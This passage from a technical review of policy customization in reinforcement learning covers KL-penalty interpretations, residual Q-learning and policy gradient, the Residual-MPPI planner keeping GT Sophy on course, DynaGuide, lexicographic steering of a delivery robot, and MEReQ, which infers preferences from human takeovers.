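Part of the sum reading holds even if the reference isn't optimal for anything. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026), which studies diffusion models, shows that replacing one reference with another under a KL penalty of weight τ is the same as adding the reward τ·log(new reference/old reference). Choosing a reference therefore always means choosing part of the reward. This identity applies to the divergence between finished outputs. The paper's training penalty instead compares intermediate generation steps, and the paper doesn't claim that the two are equal.

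Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offer a third description, in which the reference policy is a prior belief, the reward is evidence, and the best penalised policy is the updated belief. They argue that this separates deciding which distribution of behaviour one wants from finding a policy that approximates it, two problems that reinforcement learning tends to mix up.

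### When the reference moves

The sum reading also shows what happens when developers replace the reference during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from the same training. *Local Search for Policy Iteration in Continuous Control* (2020) distinguishes algorithms that trade reward against closeness to a reference from a related family that updates both the policy and the reference and can converge to the optimum of the reward alone.

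Suppose α and β are both 1, and the new policy becomes the reference after each round. The first round optimizes r + r_R, the second r + 2r_R and the tenth r + 10r_R. The delivery agent's share for route B rises from 20% to 40%, then 65%, then 83%. Each round changes the policy modestly, but the relative weight of the original goal keeps falling.

RIFT, the method from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, works in rounds of this kind, applying residual Q-learning to its own latest policy. The original goal fades faster when each round gives the old goal a weight ω below 1. If every round reached its optimum, four rounds at ω = 0.5 would leave the original reward with a weight of 1/16 and the penalty for emergency stops with a weight of 1.875. Keeping the first policy as the permanent reference avoids this fading.

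### Where the assumptions fail

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation describes an ideal case. A trained reference policy may be neither optimal nor maximum-entropy. Its temperature may be unknown, and the user may want the new policy to be more or less random than the old one.

Their own experiments include a further departure, the single spread σ that the simulated robots use in all states. For one joint command with centre μ(s), this gives

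β log π(a|s) = constant − β·(a − μ(s))² / 2σ²

The closeness penalty reflects what the original policy would do, but not which departures from it would most harm the original task. With a reference policy of this kind, an objective meant to combine the original and new goals acts much like a limit on change.

The single spread produced stronger references. The best Ant reference scored 4,581 with a single spread and 3,915 with a separate spread for each state, and the best Hopper reference scored 3,689 and 2,512, respectively. The paper makes this comparison only for the references, not for policies customized from them, so it remains unclear whether a weaker but more informative reference would be a better starting point.

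The training software can break the equivalence too. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) started small policies at the reference and trained them towards a known optimum. With two gradient estimates, the policies got no closer to it. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) explains the general problem. The divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy changes which samples appear, and differentiating only what is inside the average misses that effect. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a fix that uses the K3 estimator to report the divergence and K2 to compute the gradient. The K2 gradient is correct when the samples come from the current policy.

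### Two weights instead of one

Since the assumptions fail, Wang and colleagues see no reason to keep β in both places. They replace the penalised reward with

r_R(s,a) + ω′ log π(a|s) − α̂ log π̂(a|s)

The fidelity weight ω′ now sets how strongly the reference policy influences the new one, and the temperature α̂ sets how random the new one is. A plain KL penalty is the special case where ω′ = α̂. In a one-step choice, the best policy gives each action its old probability raised to the power ω′/α̂, multiplied by exp(r_R/α̂) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

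The table shows what this does to the delivery agent when route B earns a reward of 1 and the other routes earn nothing.

| ω′ | α̂ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

With ω′ = 2, route B becomes less common than before even though the user rewards it. The reward keeps B from falling to 7%, but squaring the old probabilities lowers B's share by more than the reward raises it. The reward would have to exceed 1.14 to bring B above its old 20%. With ω′ = 0.5, route C becomes more common although the user didn't ask for it.

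The split for ω′ = 2 looks like a malfunction on the restraint reading, but it is what the user asked for on the sum reading, which treats log π as a goal. If the reference policy's temperature was 1, this setting gives the original reward a weight of 2, and A was the better route by that reward.

### Residual Policy Gradient

Residual Q-learning requires a Q-function, but many robot controllers are trained with *policy gradient* methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected. Wang and colleagues extended policy customization to these methods by training on the split reward above.

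The reward now contains the policy's own probability, so adjusting the policy also changes the reward. This adds a term to the gradient that averages to zero, because the probabilities of all actions must always add up to one. A developer can therefore treat −α̂ log π̂ as an ordinary number in the reward. For PPO, the most common policy gradient algorithm, the developer adds two terms to the reward and deletes the usual entropy term from the loss.

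The usual entropy bonus rewards randomness only in the current state, whereas a maximum-entropy policy is also rewarded for randomness in later states. In a preliminary test without customization, HalfCheetah averaged 4,994 over five training runs with the full bonus, which counts every step's randomness once. It averaged 3,292 with the usual bonus, 2,255 with no bonus, and −115 with a version that counted the current step twice. Ant showed no such benefit, averaging 3,846 with the full bonus and 3,919 with none. The runs with the usual bonus also used different entropy coefficients, so tuning may explain part of the gap between the usual and full bonuses.

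For the main experiment, the researchers used the best policy for each of three robots as the reference. The new policy started as a copy of the reference's network and trained for five million further steps. The first 5% of those steps went partly to fitting a new value function, because the old one no longer matched the reward. HalfCheetah had to limit a hind-leg angle, Ant had to move sideways, and Hopper had to jump higher. The comparison included training on the new reward alone, training with a plain KL penalty, and training from scratch on both rewards.

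| Robot and score | Reference | New reward only | Plain KL | Split weights | From scratch on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, total | 5,357 | −1,314 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
| HalfCheetah, original task | 5,897 | −1,150 | 5,776 | 5,845 | 6,011 |
| Ant, total | 4,875 | 4,341 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |
| Ant, original task | 4,581 | 726 | 369 | 1,341 | 3,543 |
| Hopper, total | 5,134 | 3,715 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
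| Hopper, original task | 3,689 | 2,224 | 2,400 | 2,952 | 3,669 |

The split scored higher than the plain penalty on all three robots, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra flexibility. Judging by the weights, at least part of the difference may have a simpler explanation.

| Robot | Reference temperature, also the plain KL weight | ω′ with split weights | Weight on the original reward that the theory implies |
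|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.135 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| Ant | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Hopper | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |

For Ant, a plain penalty of 0.0001 per nat is very weak, since a departure of 1,000 nats subtracts only a tenth of a point. The split version weighted the reference a hundred times as heavily. The researchers tried only one plain KL weight per robot, so the experiment can't show whether Ant benefited from having two separate weights or just from a heavier one. A plain penalty of 0.01 would have been the obvious control.

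HalfCheetah is the clearest case for the sum reading. Both methods cut the average joint angle from 0.54 to 0.36 and kept at least 98% of the running score, while training on the new reward alone destroyed that score. The split leads plain KL by only 70 points, and that lead could easily disappear in a repeat. These scores come from the best checkpoints of five training runs, and in the preliminary test the best HalfCheetah policy beat its five-run average by about 900 points.

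Ant's total score rose from 4,875 to 5,568 even though its reward on the original task fell by 71%, because its sideways reward rose from 294 to 4,227. This is a success by the paper's main measure, which adds the two rewards with equal weight. A user who wanted a robot that still runs forwards would probably disagree.

The Ant result is also hard to reconcile with the theory. An agent that maximised 100·r + r_R should do at least as well on the original task as one trained from scratch on r + r_R, which scored 3,543. The customized Ant scored 1,341. Either it was still far from the optimum after five million steps, or log π represented the original reward very poorly. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to reference policies that don't meet the theory's assumptions, and the single spread makes that plausible.

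In Hopper, even training from scratch on both rewards improved the total by only 9 points, so there was almost nothing to gain. The split gained 5 points on the new task but lost 738 on the old one, which is worse than leaving the agent unchanged. The agent's average height rose from 1.44 to 1.50, but the height reward accumulates over an episode, so the small gain in that reward suggests that some episodes ended early.

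Li and colleagues had tested the same two preferences on Ant and Hopper in 2023, using residual soft actor-critic and reference policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their Ant's score on the original task fell from 5,528 to 3,081, not far below the 3,546 of an agent trained from scratch on both rewards. Their Hopper improved on both tasks, rising from 3,218 to 3,429 on the original. The two papers used different training algorithms and settings, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, soft actor-critic trains for maximum entropy and normally lets the spread of actions vary between states, which is closer to what the derivation requires.

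### Why the KL penalty failed in the parking task

The 2023 paper seems to contradict the sum reading. Li and colleagues added a KL penalty to the reward in their Parking task and trained with soft actor-critic, but the success rate stayed close to zero throughout training. They concluded that closeness in probability is not enough when the new reward contains so little information about the old task. Two years later, two of the same researchers and new coauthors argued in *Residual Policy Gradient* that such a penalty can carry the old task.

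Another experiment in the 2023 paper largely resolves the conflict. Li and colleagues also trained soft actor-critic on the reward r_R + ω′ log π, which provably has the same optimum as residual Q-learning. Like the KL version, it failed to park, while residual Q-learning from the reinforcement-learning reference succeeded 98.7% of the time. Because the two methods share an optimum, the problem was what Korbak and Perez would call the approximation, not the target. The KL version may have failed for the same reason, so its failure is weak evidence against its objective.

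Li and colleagues attribute the second failure to the Q-network having to estimate Q_R + ω′ log π as a whole when log π is in the reward. Residual Q-learning takes log π for the current action directly from the reference and leaves only Q_R to the network. The difference is large when the reference is precise. With a spread of 0.1, moving a command 0.3 from the centre lowers log π by 4.5, and the network has to reproduce that drop around a different centre in every state. Rudner and colleagues found that a small spread destabilises training even when the algorithm knows log π exactly, so having to estimate it as well can only make training less stable.

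Two details may have added to the trouble. Soft actor-critic normally adds its own entropy bonus, and the KL penalty already contains one. If both were active with equal weights and there were no new preference, the agent would aim for probabilities proportional to the square roots of the old ones. The delivery agent's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and that extra randomness would make it harder for a car to stop in a narrow slot. Residual Q-learning also began training with a temporarily raised ω′, which Li and colleagues describe only for that method. If the other two methods went without it, they had a harder start.

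Later work supports this explanation. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that training converges to the best penalised policy when the KL term is included in both value estimation and policy improvement. The proof assumes a finite set of actions and exact values, conditions that Parking doesn't meet, but it rules out a basic flaw in the objective. The plain KL agent for HalfCheetah also trained successfully with the same kind of reward that failed in Parking. It used a different algorithm, started from the reference's own network and kept 98% of its running score. Nobody has yet shown that the same changes would fix the Parking agent.

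The greedy method from the 2023 paper, however, does change the objective, because it applies the KL penalty when updating the policy but leaves it out of the value estimates. Its lower success rate in Parking is evidence against a short-sighted penalty, but it is not evidence about a penalty that includes all future steps.

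## Can an agent be adjusted while it runs, without further training?

The trained versions of residual Q-learning don't need the original reward, but the agent must still train for 100,000 steps or more before it is used. A planner avoids this training. At every step, it predicts the outcomes of various actions, scores them by the add-on reward and log π, and acts on the result. The policy network doesn't change, so a user can change or withdraw the preference at any moment. But the planner needs a dynamics model and must finish computing before the next action is due.

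### Searching a tree of possible futures

Li and colleagues turned residual Q-learning into a planner by combining it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The root of the tree is the current state, and each branch is an action that leads to a predicted next state. For every action at every branching point, the search stores an estimate of the residual Q-function Q_R and a count of visits. It repeats three steps:

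1. The search follows branches from the root to the edge of the tree. It draws most actions in proportion to exp((Q_R + ω′ log π)/α̂), the formula for the customized policy, and picks the rest at random. Random picks become rarer as visits accumulate.
2. From the edge, the reference policy acts in the simulator, and the search adds up the add-on reward that it collects.
3. The search passes this total back along the path, applies the residual Q-learning update at each branching point, and extends the tree.

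The second step assumes that the agent returns to its original policy after the last step in the tree. In the Highway task, where the preference is to keep right, this underestimates how much the customized car could still drive in the right lane. The error matters less as the tree extends closer to the end of the drive.

With the reference trained by reinforcement learning, tree search moved the car's average lane position from 0.46 to 0.96, where 1 is the rightmost lane, and 98.0% of drives ended without a collision. The policy trained with residual Q-learning had reached an average lane position of 0.97 and avoided collisions in 97.2% of drives. With the imitation-trained reference, tree search avoided collisions in 97% of drives, compared with 93% for the trained policy. That difference may be due to chance because Li and colleagues ran only 100 drives with tree search. An agent with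 a true rate of 93% would avoid collisions in at least 97 of 100 drives about 7% of the time.

The planner also made its predictions with the Highway simulator itself, so they contained no model error, an advantage a real car would lack. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using traffic models learned from large driving datasets, which they had not yet tried.

A tree also needs a short list of actions at each branching point. Dividing throttle and steering into 20 levels each would give 400 actions and 160,000 two-step sequences.

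### Planning with continuous actions

Residual-MPPI, which Wang and colleagues used to keep GT Sophy off the grass, handles continuous actions by sampling. It builds on model predictive path integral control (MPPI), an established planner that tries many variations of a plan and averages the good ones. At each step of the real task, it does the following:

1. It runs the reference policy forward in the dynamics model for T steps, always taking the most likely action. The result is a draft plan.
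2. It makes K copies of the draft and adds Gaussian noise to their actions. The researchers found that keeping the unchanged draft among the candidates made sampling more stable.
3. It runs each copy through the dynamics model and adds up γᵗ·[r_R + ω′ log π(a|s)] over the T steps. A further term corrects for having centred the noise on the draft.
4. It weights each copy in proportion to exp(score/λ), where λ is a temperature, and shifts the draft by the weighted average of the noise.
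5. The agent carries out only the first action, observes the real next state and starts again.

Suppose GT Sophy's draft action clips the grass. One copy steers 0.04 further from the edge, stays on the course and scores −1 because it is slightly unusual under the reference policy. Another steers 0.08 further and scores −2. At λ = 0.5, the value used for GT Sophy, the copies get weights of 88% and 12%, while the add-on reward's huge penalty reduces the draft's weight to almost zero. The car therefore steers about 0.045 further from the grass. The log π term gives the most weight to the smallest change that avoids the penalty.

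The exponential weights connect the planner to maximum-entropy policies. If the environment is deterministic and future rewards aren't discounted, such a policy produces each action sequence with a probability proportional to exp((sum of rewards + soft value of the last state)/α). Wang and colleagues show that MPPI has the same target distribution if λ equals α, the score includes that last soft value, and the noise is infinitely wide.

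The noise in their experiments was narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.035 for GT Sophy, whose commands run from −1 to 1, and between 0.005 and 0.02 for the simulated robots. The planner therefore searches only near the actions the reference policy would have taken, which keeps the agent somewhat faithful to that policy even without log π in the score.

### What log π contributes beyond the planning horizon

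A planner that predicts only 1.5 seconds ahead can't detect that a car is going too fast for a bend two seconds away. Planners usually add an estimate of the value of the last predicted state to account for what happens later. Users who have only a released policy lack this estimate, but log π partly replaces it.

For a maximum-entropy reference, α log π adds up over a complete trajectory to the original return minus the soft value of the starting state. If a plan stops after T steps, the sum also includes the soft value of its last state. Without discounting, in a deterministic environment,

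α·Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Σ rₜ + V(s_T) − V(s₀)

Every plan starts from the same state, so V(s₀) doesn't affect the comparison. V(s_T) is the old policy's expected return on the original task after the plan ends.

Suppose that accelerating towards the bend earns 5 points more than braking over the next 1.5 seconds, but leaves the car in a state worth 50 points less. A planner that uses the original reward without a value function ranks accelerating higher. If it instead scores each plan by summing α log π over the plan's steps, braking comes out 45 points ahead.

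The replacement is only partial because V(s_T) was learned for the original task and doesn't include the add-on reward after the horizon. The planner therefore can't account for a line that stays on the course now but forces the car onto the grass two seconds later. Wang and colleagues suggest filling this gap with a residual Q-function learned from data collected during use. For GT Sophy, they also used a planning discount of 0.8 per step, far below the 0.9896 used in training, so the values don't cancel exactly. At 0.8, the last of 15 steps has only 4% of the weight of the first.

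### Results on four simulated robots

Wang and colleagues tested the planner on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. HalfCheetah and Swimmer had to limit the angle of one joint, Hopper had to jump higher, and Ant had to move sideways as well as forwards. They also tested three variants of the planner: one without log π, one that replaced log π with the original reward, and one that replaced it with the original reward plus the reference's value function. The table gives the sum of the original and add-on rewards, averaged over 500 episodes.

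| Robot | Reference | Planning without log π | Residual-MPPI | Planning with the original reward | Original reward and value function | Policy trained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,001 | 1,940 | 1,936 | 1,850 | 1,761 | 2,150 |
| Swimmer | −245 | −59 | −60 | −149 | −206 | −4 |
| Hopper | 7,253 | 7,367 | 7,363 | 6,121 | 7,244 | 7,825 |
| Ant | 6,334 | 6,104 | 6,847 | 5,161 | 6,437 | 7,409 |

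Residual-MPPI improved on the reference for all four robots, but log π made a clear difference only for Ant. The fidelity weights help explain this. Ant had the largest, 0.01. For HalfCheetah, ω′ was 0.0000001, so making an action one nat less likely under the reference lowered its score only as much as changing a joint angle by a hundred-millionth of a radian. For Hopper, one nat was equivalent to 20 nanometres of height. On the robots other than Ant, the narrow search around the draft must have been almost entirely responsible for preserving the old behaviour.

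Wang and colleagues argue that Residual-MPPI beats planning with the original reward because log π carries information from beyond the planning horizon. Only the Ant results support this, since on the other three robots the planner without log π did just as well. The horizon for those three was between two and eight steps, and optimizing the original reward over so few steps gave worse results than ignoring it.

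A likely reason the value-function planner scored lower than Residual-MPPI is that it gave the original task full weight, while Residual-MPPI could use a small ω′. In Swimmer, for example, the value-function planner kept 335 of the 346 points for swimming but reduced the joint angle only from 0.59 to 0.54. A lack of long-term information about the original task doesn't explain its lower scores, because by the equation above, the original reward plus the final value is nearly the same objective as log π with ω′ set to α.

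Swimmer also shows that a badly chosen weight can make it optimal to abandon the original task. The reference earned 346 points for swimming and lost 591 for bending the joint, so a robot that hardly moved would do better overall by scoring about zero on both. The policy trained on both rewards earned 2 points for swimming and lost 6 for bending, and it was the best Swimmer policy in the experiment by the paper's main measure.

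Residual-MPPI kept 276 points for swimming and cut the penalty to 336. It scored worse overall because a planner that looks five steps ahead and makes small changes is unlikely to find that giving up swimming raises the score. Most users would still prefer the robot that swims. For the total to reflect that preference, they would have to multiply the swimming reward by more than 1.2, since 1.2 × 276 is about 331.

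Planning close to the reference policy is a disadvantage when the user needs a large change. With an imitation-trained HalfCheetah policy as the reference, Residual-MPPI reduced the joint angle only from 0.33 to 0.28 and raised the total score from −971 to −415. Residual soft actor-critic, after four million training steps, reduced the angle to 0.03 and raised the total score to 2,112.

The paper's main text gives 2,000 steps as the amount of data used to train the dynamics model, but the appendix lists 200,000. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because the researchers compare the planner with a residual soft actor-critic trained for 200,000 steps and call that an equivalent amount of data. After those 200,000 steps, residual soft actor-critic scored below the unmodified reference on three of the four reinforcement-learning references, so the planner does need less data. After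 four million steps, residual soft actor-critic beat the planner on all four, though only narrowly on Ant (6,963 to 6,847).

### Keeping GT Sophy on the course

GT Sophy was a harder test because the researchers had to learn a model of how the car behaves, and planning had to finish within a tenth of a second. The model took the last eight observations as input. It used separate neural networks to predict quantities that are hard to infer, such as the load on each wheel, and to predict the rest of the car's motion. It then computed the shape of the road ahead from a known map. The researchers trained the model on its error over five steps rather than one, because small errors accumulate when a planner feeds predictions back into the model.

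For each action, the planner sampled 500 sequences of 15 steps and averaged only the best 24 (4.8%). With ω′ at 3 and λ at 0.5, lowering the first action's log-probability under the reference by one nat reduced a sequence's weight about 400-fold. Log π therefore had far more influence here than for HalfCheetah, where the same change reduced the weight by 0.2%.

The researchers collected about 2,000 laps of data (roughly 65 hours of driving) by running GT Sophy's own policy with some random noise added. After testing the planner, they tuned the dynamics model on about 100 laps the planner had driven, because staying on the course takes the car to places GT Sophy rarely visits.

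| Driver | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off course per lap |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy | 117.8 | 93.1 |
| Residual-MPPI, before tuning the model | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| Residual-MPPI, after tuning the model | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Residual soft actor-critic | 130.0 | 0.9 |

The tuned planner spent less than half a second of each lap off the course, and Wang and colleagues describe the remaining violations as slight touches of the boundary. It changed GT Sophy's actions considerably in corners, where a user would want the changes, and very little on straights.

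The planner also made the car about five seconds slower. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because cutting across the grass was part of what made GT Sophy fast. Nobody trained an agent on both rewards in this game, so the best possible lap time within the limits is unknown. The trained alternative, residual soft actor-critic, was more cautious and stayed near the middle of the course.

According to the paper, that agent needed more than 80,000 laps. Its appendix lists ten million training samples, which would be closer to 8,000 laps if each sample is one control step. The planner used about 2,100 laps, which is much less data by either count. After 2,000 laps of training, the trained agent still couldn't complete a lap.

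Planning without log π sent the car off the track at the first corner, and planning with the original reward failed at the same corner. These failures are the strongest evidence in the paper that log π carries long-term information, since both planners also started from GT Sophy's own actions. A longer horizon or an accurate value function might have prevented the second failure, but the researchers couldn't test the value function because they had no access to GT Sophy's value network.

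Choosing ω′ still takes trial and error. In further tests, a larger ω′ gave faster laps with more time off the course, as expected, but a very small one worsened both lap time and time off the course. The planner has only 100 milliseconds for each decision, so a longer horizon leaves time for fewer samples.

The researchers then replaced the car's hard racing tyres with soft ones without retraining the original model. GT Sophy's off-course steps rose from 93 to about 132 per lap, while the untuned planner's stayed at about 8. Replanning at every step probably helped the planner, since each new observation corrects the previous prediction. But GT Sophy lapped a second faster on the soft tyres, which suggests they gripped better, so the test is weak evidence about performance on a wet track.

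### Steering policies that don't supply log π

Robot policies that refine random noise into an action are hard to use in this kind of planning because they don't supply usable action probabilities. *Diffusion policies* refine the noise through a series of small corrections, and *flow-matching policies* move it along a learned velocity field. Both are often part of *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *ReinFlow* (2025) notes that flow-matching policies have an exact formula for log π, but computing it requires a numerical integral and an estimate of how the velocity field spreads out at each point. Even an approximate calculation could be too slow for Residual-MPPI, which needs log π for 7,500 actions every tenth of a second when it adjusts GT Sophy.

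The simplest alternative is to draw several actions from the unchanged policy and execute the one that best satisfies the preference. In *Do What You Say* (2025), a vision-language-action model writes a plan in words, then generates several action sequences. A simulator or learned model predicts their outcomes, and a separate vision-language model chooses the sequence that best fits the plan. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses no outside judge. It measures confidence by the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities and those the same model produces when parts of the instruction and state are hidden. Choosing actions this way makes the robot more reliable at its existing task but doesn't introduce a new preference.

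Choosing among actions sampled from the reference policy keeps the agent close to that policy and doesn't require knowing its probabilities. Picking one of N samples can multiply an action's probability by at most N, so the KL divergence for that decision can't exceed log N, which is 2.77 nats for 16 samples. The same limit makes rare behaviour hard to produce. If the reference policy does what the user wants 1% of the time, 16 samples include that behaviour only about 15% of the time.

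*RL²-VLA* (2026) adds steered actions to the ordinary samples, and a scoring model then chooses among them all. When a robot received instructions in unfamiliar wording, this method raised its success rate by an average of 10.1% over a baseline that rephrased the instructions.

For models that generate actions as a sequence of discrete tokens, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) fixes part of the action by inserting tokens derived from the user's input, then lets the frozen policy generate the rest. Because such models assign a probability to each token, log π should be available in principle.

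*DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) influences a diffusion policy's action while the policy is still generating it. The user supplies pictures of desired outcomes and, if necessary, undesired ones. A dynamics model uses the current camera image and the partly formed action to predict what the scene will look like much later. It represents the scene with features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network, so that its prediction can be compared with the user's pictures. The resulting score d is high when the prediction resembles the desired pictures and low when it resembles the undesired ones.

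At each correction step, the method computes the gradient of d with respect to the action, multiplies it by a guidance strength s, and adds the result to the policy's own correction. In theory, this kind of guidance samples approximately from π(a)·exp(s·d), which has the same form as the closed-form optimum, with d as the add-on reward and s in place of 1/β. The frozen policy's corrections already supply the factor π(a), so the method doesn't need to calculate it.

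The approximation can fail if s is large, because the gradient pushes the half-finished action into a region where the policy's corrections are unreliable. Later corrections build on the error, and the movement becomes jerky or incoherent. Du and Song therefore repeat each correction several times with fresh noise before moving to the next one, which gives the policy more chances to bring the action back toward ones similar to those it was trained on. They report that this allows stronger guidance without ruining the movement.

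In a simulated room with drawers, switches and a cabinet, DynaGuide produced the requested behaviour 70% of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as the unsteered policy. A policy trained to take a picture of the goal as input was nearly perfect when the pictures matched the scene. When the pictures showed the target object in the right position but everything else was random, it succeeded less than 10% of the time, and DynaGuide did 5.4 times as well on average.

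Du and Song also removed 99% of the examples of turning on a switch from the policy's training data. Guidance still produced that behaviour 40% of the time, more often than using the same dynamics model to choose among samples did. On a real robot, they steered a published policy that picks up one of two cups at random, and the robot took the cup of the requested colour 72.5% of the time. When another cup hid the requested one, the robot found it 80% of the time.

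In these tasks, unlike keeping GT Sophy off the grass, the user mostly selects one of several things the robot can already do. Du and Song acknowledge that pictures of outcomes can't easily specify how the robot should reach them. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) raises a related objection to methods of this type. They handle preferences that supply a gradient or that a program can check on samples, but a complex preference may first require understanding what it means for the task.

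### A delivery robot that keeps off the lawn

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* is closer to policy customization, because the robot has to perform its usual task in a different way. In its main experiment, a simulated delivery robot has to reach front doors without crossing lawns. It also has to avoid steps of 10 centimetres or more, which it can't climb safely, and this takes priority over avoiding grass. The reference policy is NavDP, a diffusion policy that proposes 16 paths at a time from camera images.

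After NavDP has generated its 16 paths, the method fits a smooth curve to each and moves the curve's control points. With f as the lawn cost and g as the cost of untraversable ground, each round moves the points by

−η·(∇f + m·∇g), where m = max((φ − ∇f·∇g)/‖∇g‖², 0)

Here η is the step size and φ is the reduction in g that the method requires, which is larger when g is large. Suppose ∇f = (1, 0), ∇g = (−1, 1) and φ = 0.5. Reducing the lawn cost alone would raise the cost of untraversable ground just as fast. The formula gives m = 0.75 and a direction of (0.25, 0.75), which reduces the lawn cost at a quarter of the original rate and the cost of untraversable ground at the required rate of 0.5. When the two costs don't conflict, m is zero and the robot just avoids the grass, whereas a weighted sum would use the same m everywhere.

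The method then chooses among the 16 edited paths. It first discards those with clearly worse ground than the best, then those with clearly more lawn, then those that make clearly less progress. It uses NavDP's own value estimates to choose among the rest.

The robot stays faithful to NavDP because every path starts as one of NavDP's own samples and each round can move a control point by at most 15 centimetres. This is a looser restraint than a penalty on log π, because fifteen rounds could in principle move a point by more than two metres, and the limit is the same however strongly NavDP favours its route. The only test of fidelity is whether the robot still reaches the door.

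The researchers ran 60 deliveries three times with each method. On 55 of them, the straight line to the door crossed a lawn, but every delivery had a usable route along the pavement.

| Method | Deliveries completed (of 60) | Metres on lawn per delivery | Deliveries with no lawn contact | Metres driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavDP unchanged | 44.3 | 9.24 | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| Choosing among NavDP's own paths | 48.0 | 7.01 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
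| Weighted sum, setting with the least lawn | 50.7 | 6.34 | 23.0 | 27.7 |
| Priority method | 56.0 | 2.60 | 49.3 | 36.9 |

Steering improved performance on the original task as well as adherence to the new preference, because NavDP alone often got stuck at steps that it wasn't trained to treat as barriers for this robot. Most of the gain came from editing NavDP's paths, since choosing among the existing ones helped only a little. The steered robot drove about a third further, partly because it completed more deliveries and partly because it sometimes tried short cuts that were dead ends.

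The strict priority helped here because the amount of lawn varied greatly between deliveries, and a weight that suited a short trip could fail on a long one. In a second test, the researchers steered π0, a vision-language-action model, to keep a carried object away from other things on a table. The penalties varied less in this test, and the weighted sum did about as well as the priority method. Success rose from 72% without steering to 78% with the weighted sum and 81% with the priority method. Both methods cut the distance that the object travelled too close to other things from 41 centimetres to about 35.

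That test also showed that steering without a full dynamics model still requires accurate predictions of what the robot's commands will do. Adding up π0's commands predicted that the arm would move 315 millimetres, but it moved only 98. Without correction, the method would have been steering a much longer movement than the one the robot made. Scaling the predictions to account for the measured shortfall reduced the typical error to 19 millimetres.

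In the 180 steered deliveries, the robot failed 12 times. Three failures came from simulator faults, and in six the goal lay behind the robot, which NavDP can't represent. In the other three, the robot left the pavement for ground that looked good nearby, reached a dead end and couldn't climb back up. Both costs cover only the path just ahead, so neither reflected that the door would soon be out of reach. Giving NavDP's value estimates more influence probably wouldn't have helped much, because their training didn't include this robot's limit on steps. Avoiding such traps would take a map or a planner that looks further ahead.

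## How is the user's preference turned into something the agent can optimise?

The researchers who wanted GT Sophy to keep off the grass wrote the penalty formula themselves. Most users can't write such a formula, and some preferences are hard to state at all. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who use writing assistants may not list all their preferences, or even be aware of them. Users can still react to what an agent does by taking over the controls, scoring a recording or correcting a draft, and an algorithm can try to infer an add-on reward from these reactions.

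### Learning only the difference

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour. Many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, so the method needs extra assumptions to choose among them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers sparsity, the assumption that most parts of the reward are zero.

The difference between a user's reward and the agent's may well be sparse, even though the full reward behind a person's driving is unlikely to be, since it covers speed, collisions, comfort and much else. If the user agrees with the agent about speed and collisions and just wants a different lane, there is only one number to estimate, and every correction provides evidence about it. This advantage shrinks as the user disagrees with the agent about more things.

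### Inferring a reward from takeovers

*MEReQ* applies this idea to takeovers. A person watches the agent, takes control when it departs from what they prefer, and later hands control back. The method assumes that the person's reward is

r + θ·f

where r is the unknown original reward, f is a list of measurable features such as lane position, and θ holds their unknown weights. It also assumes that the person behaves like a maximum-entropy policy for this reward.

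The best θ makes the person's recorded behaviour as probable as possible. The algorithm finds it by repeatedly moving θ in the direction of

(features in the person's segments) − (features expected from an agent with the current θ)

The first term is a count. For the second, the algorithm runs the current customized policy in a simulator, averages the features per step and scales the result to the length of the person's segments. The original reward r influences how the customized policy behaves, but residual Q-learning can produce that policy without access to r.

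Suppose the person drove for 200 steps and spent 180 of them in the right lane, while the current agent spends half its time there. The difference is 180 − 100 = 80 steps, so the weight on the right lane goes up. If retraining raises the agent's share to 80%, the difference falls to 20 steps. The weight stops changing when the agent spends as much time in the right lane as the person did.

The full procedure has three steps:

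1. The agent runs for a fixed number of steps under supervision.
2. If the person was in control for less than a chosen share of the time, training ends.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm alternates between adjusting θ and updating the policy by residual Q-learning until θ settles, then returns to the first step.

Each update refers back to the original policy, so the old goal doesn't fade from round to round as it can in RIFT.

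The method also learns from periods when the person doesn't take over. It treats the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as if the person had driven it, and leaves out the last part, where a problem was probably developing.

One approximation could bias the result, because the person's segments begin where the agent went wrong, perhaps in the left lane, while the simulated runs begin at ordinary starting points. A person who needs several steps to reach the right lane and then hands back control will seem to care less about that lane than they do.

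### How much supervision it took

In the Highway task, the supervisor wanted the car to keep right. In the other task, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal, and the supervisor wanted it to push near the bottom, where the bottle is less likely to tip over.

Each task had a version with a simulated expert and one with a human supervisor, who used a keyboard for the car and a hand controller for a real robot arm. On the highway, the simulated expert took over after two steps in a row in which it would have chosen the agent's action less than about 20% of the time.

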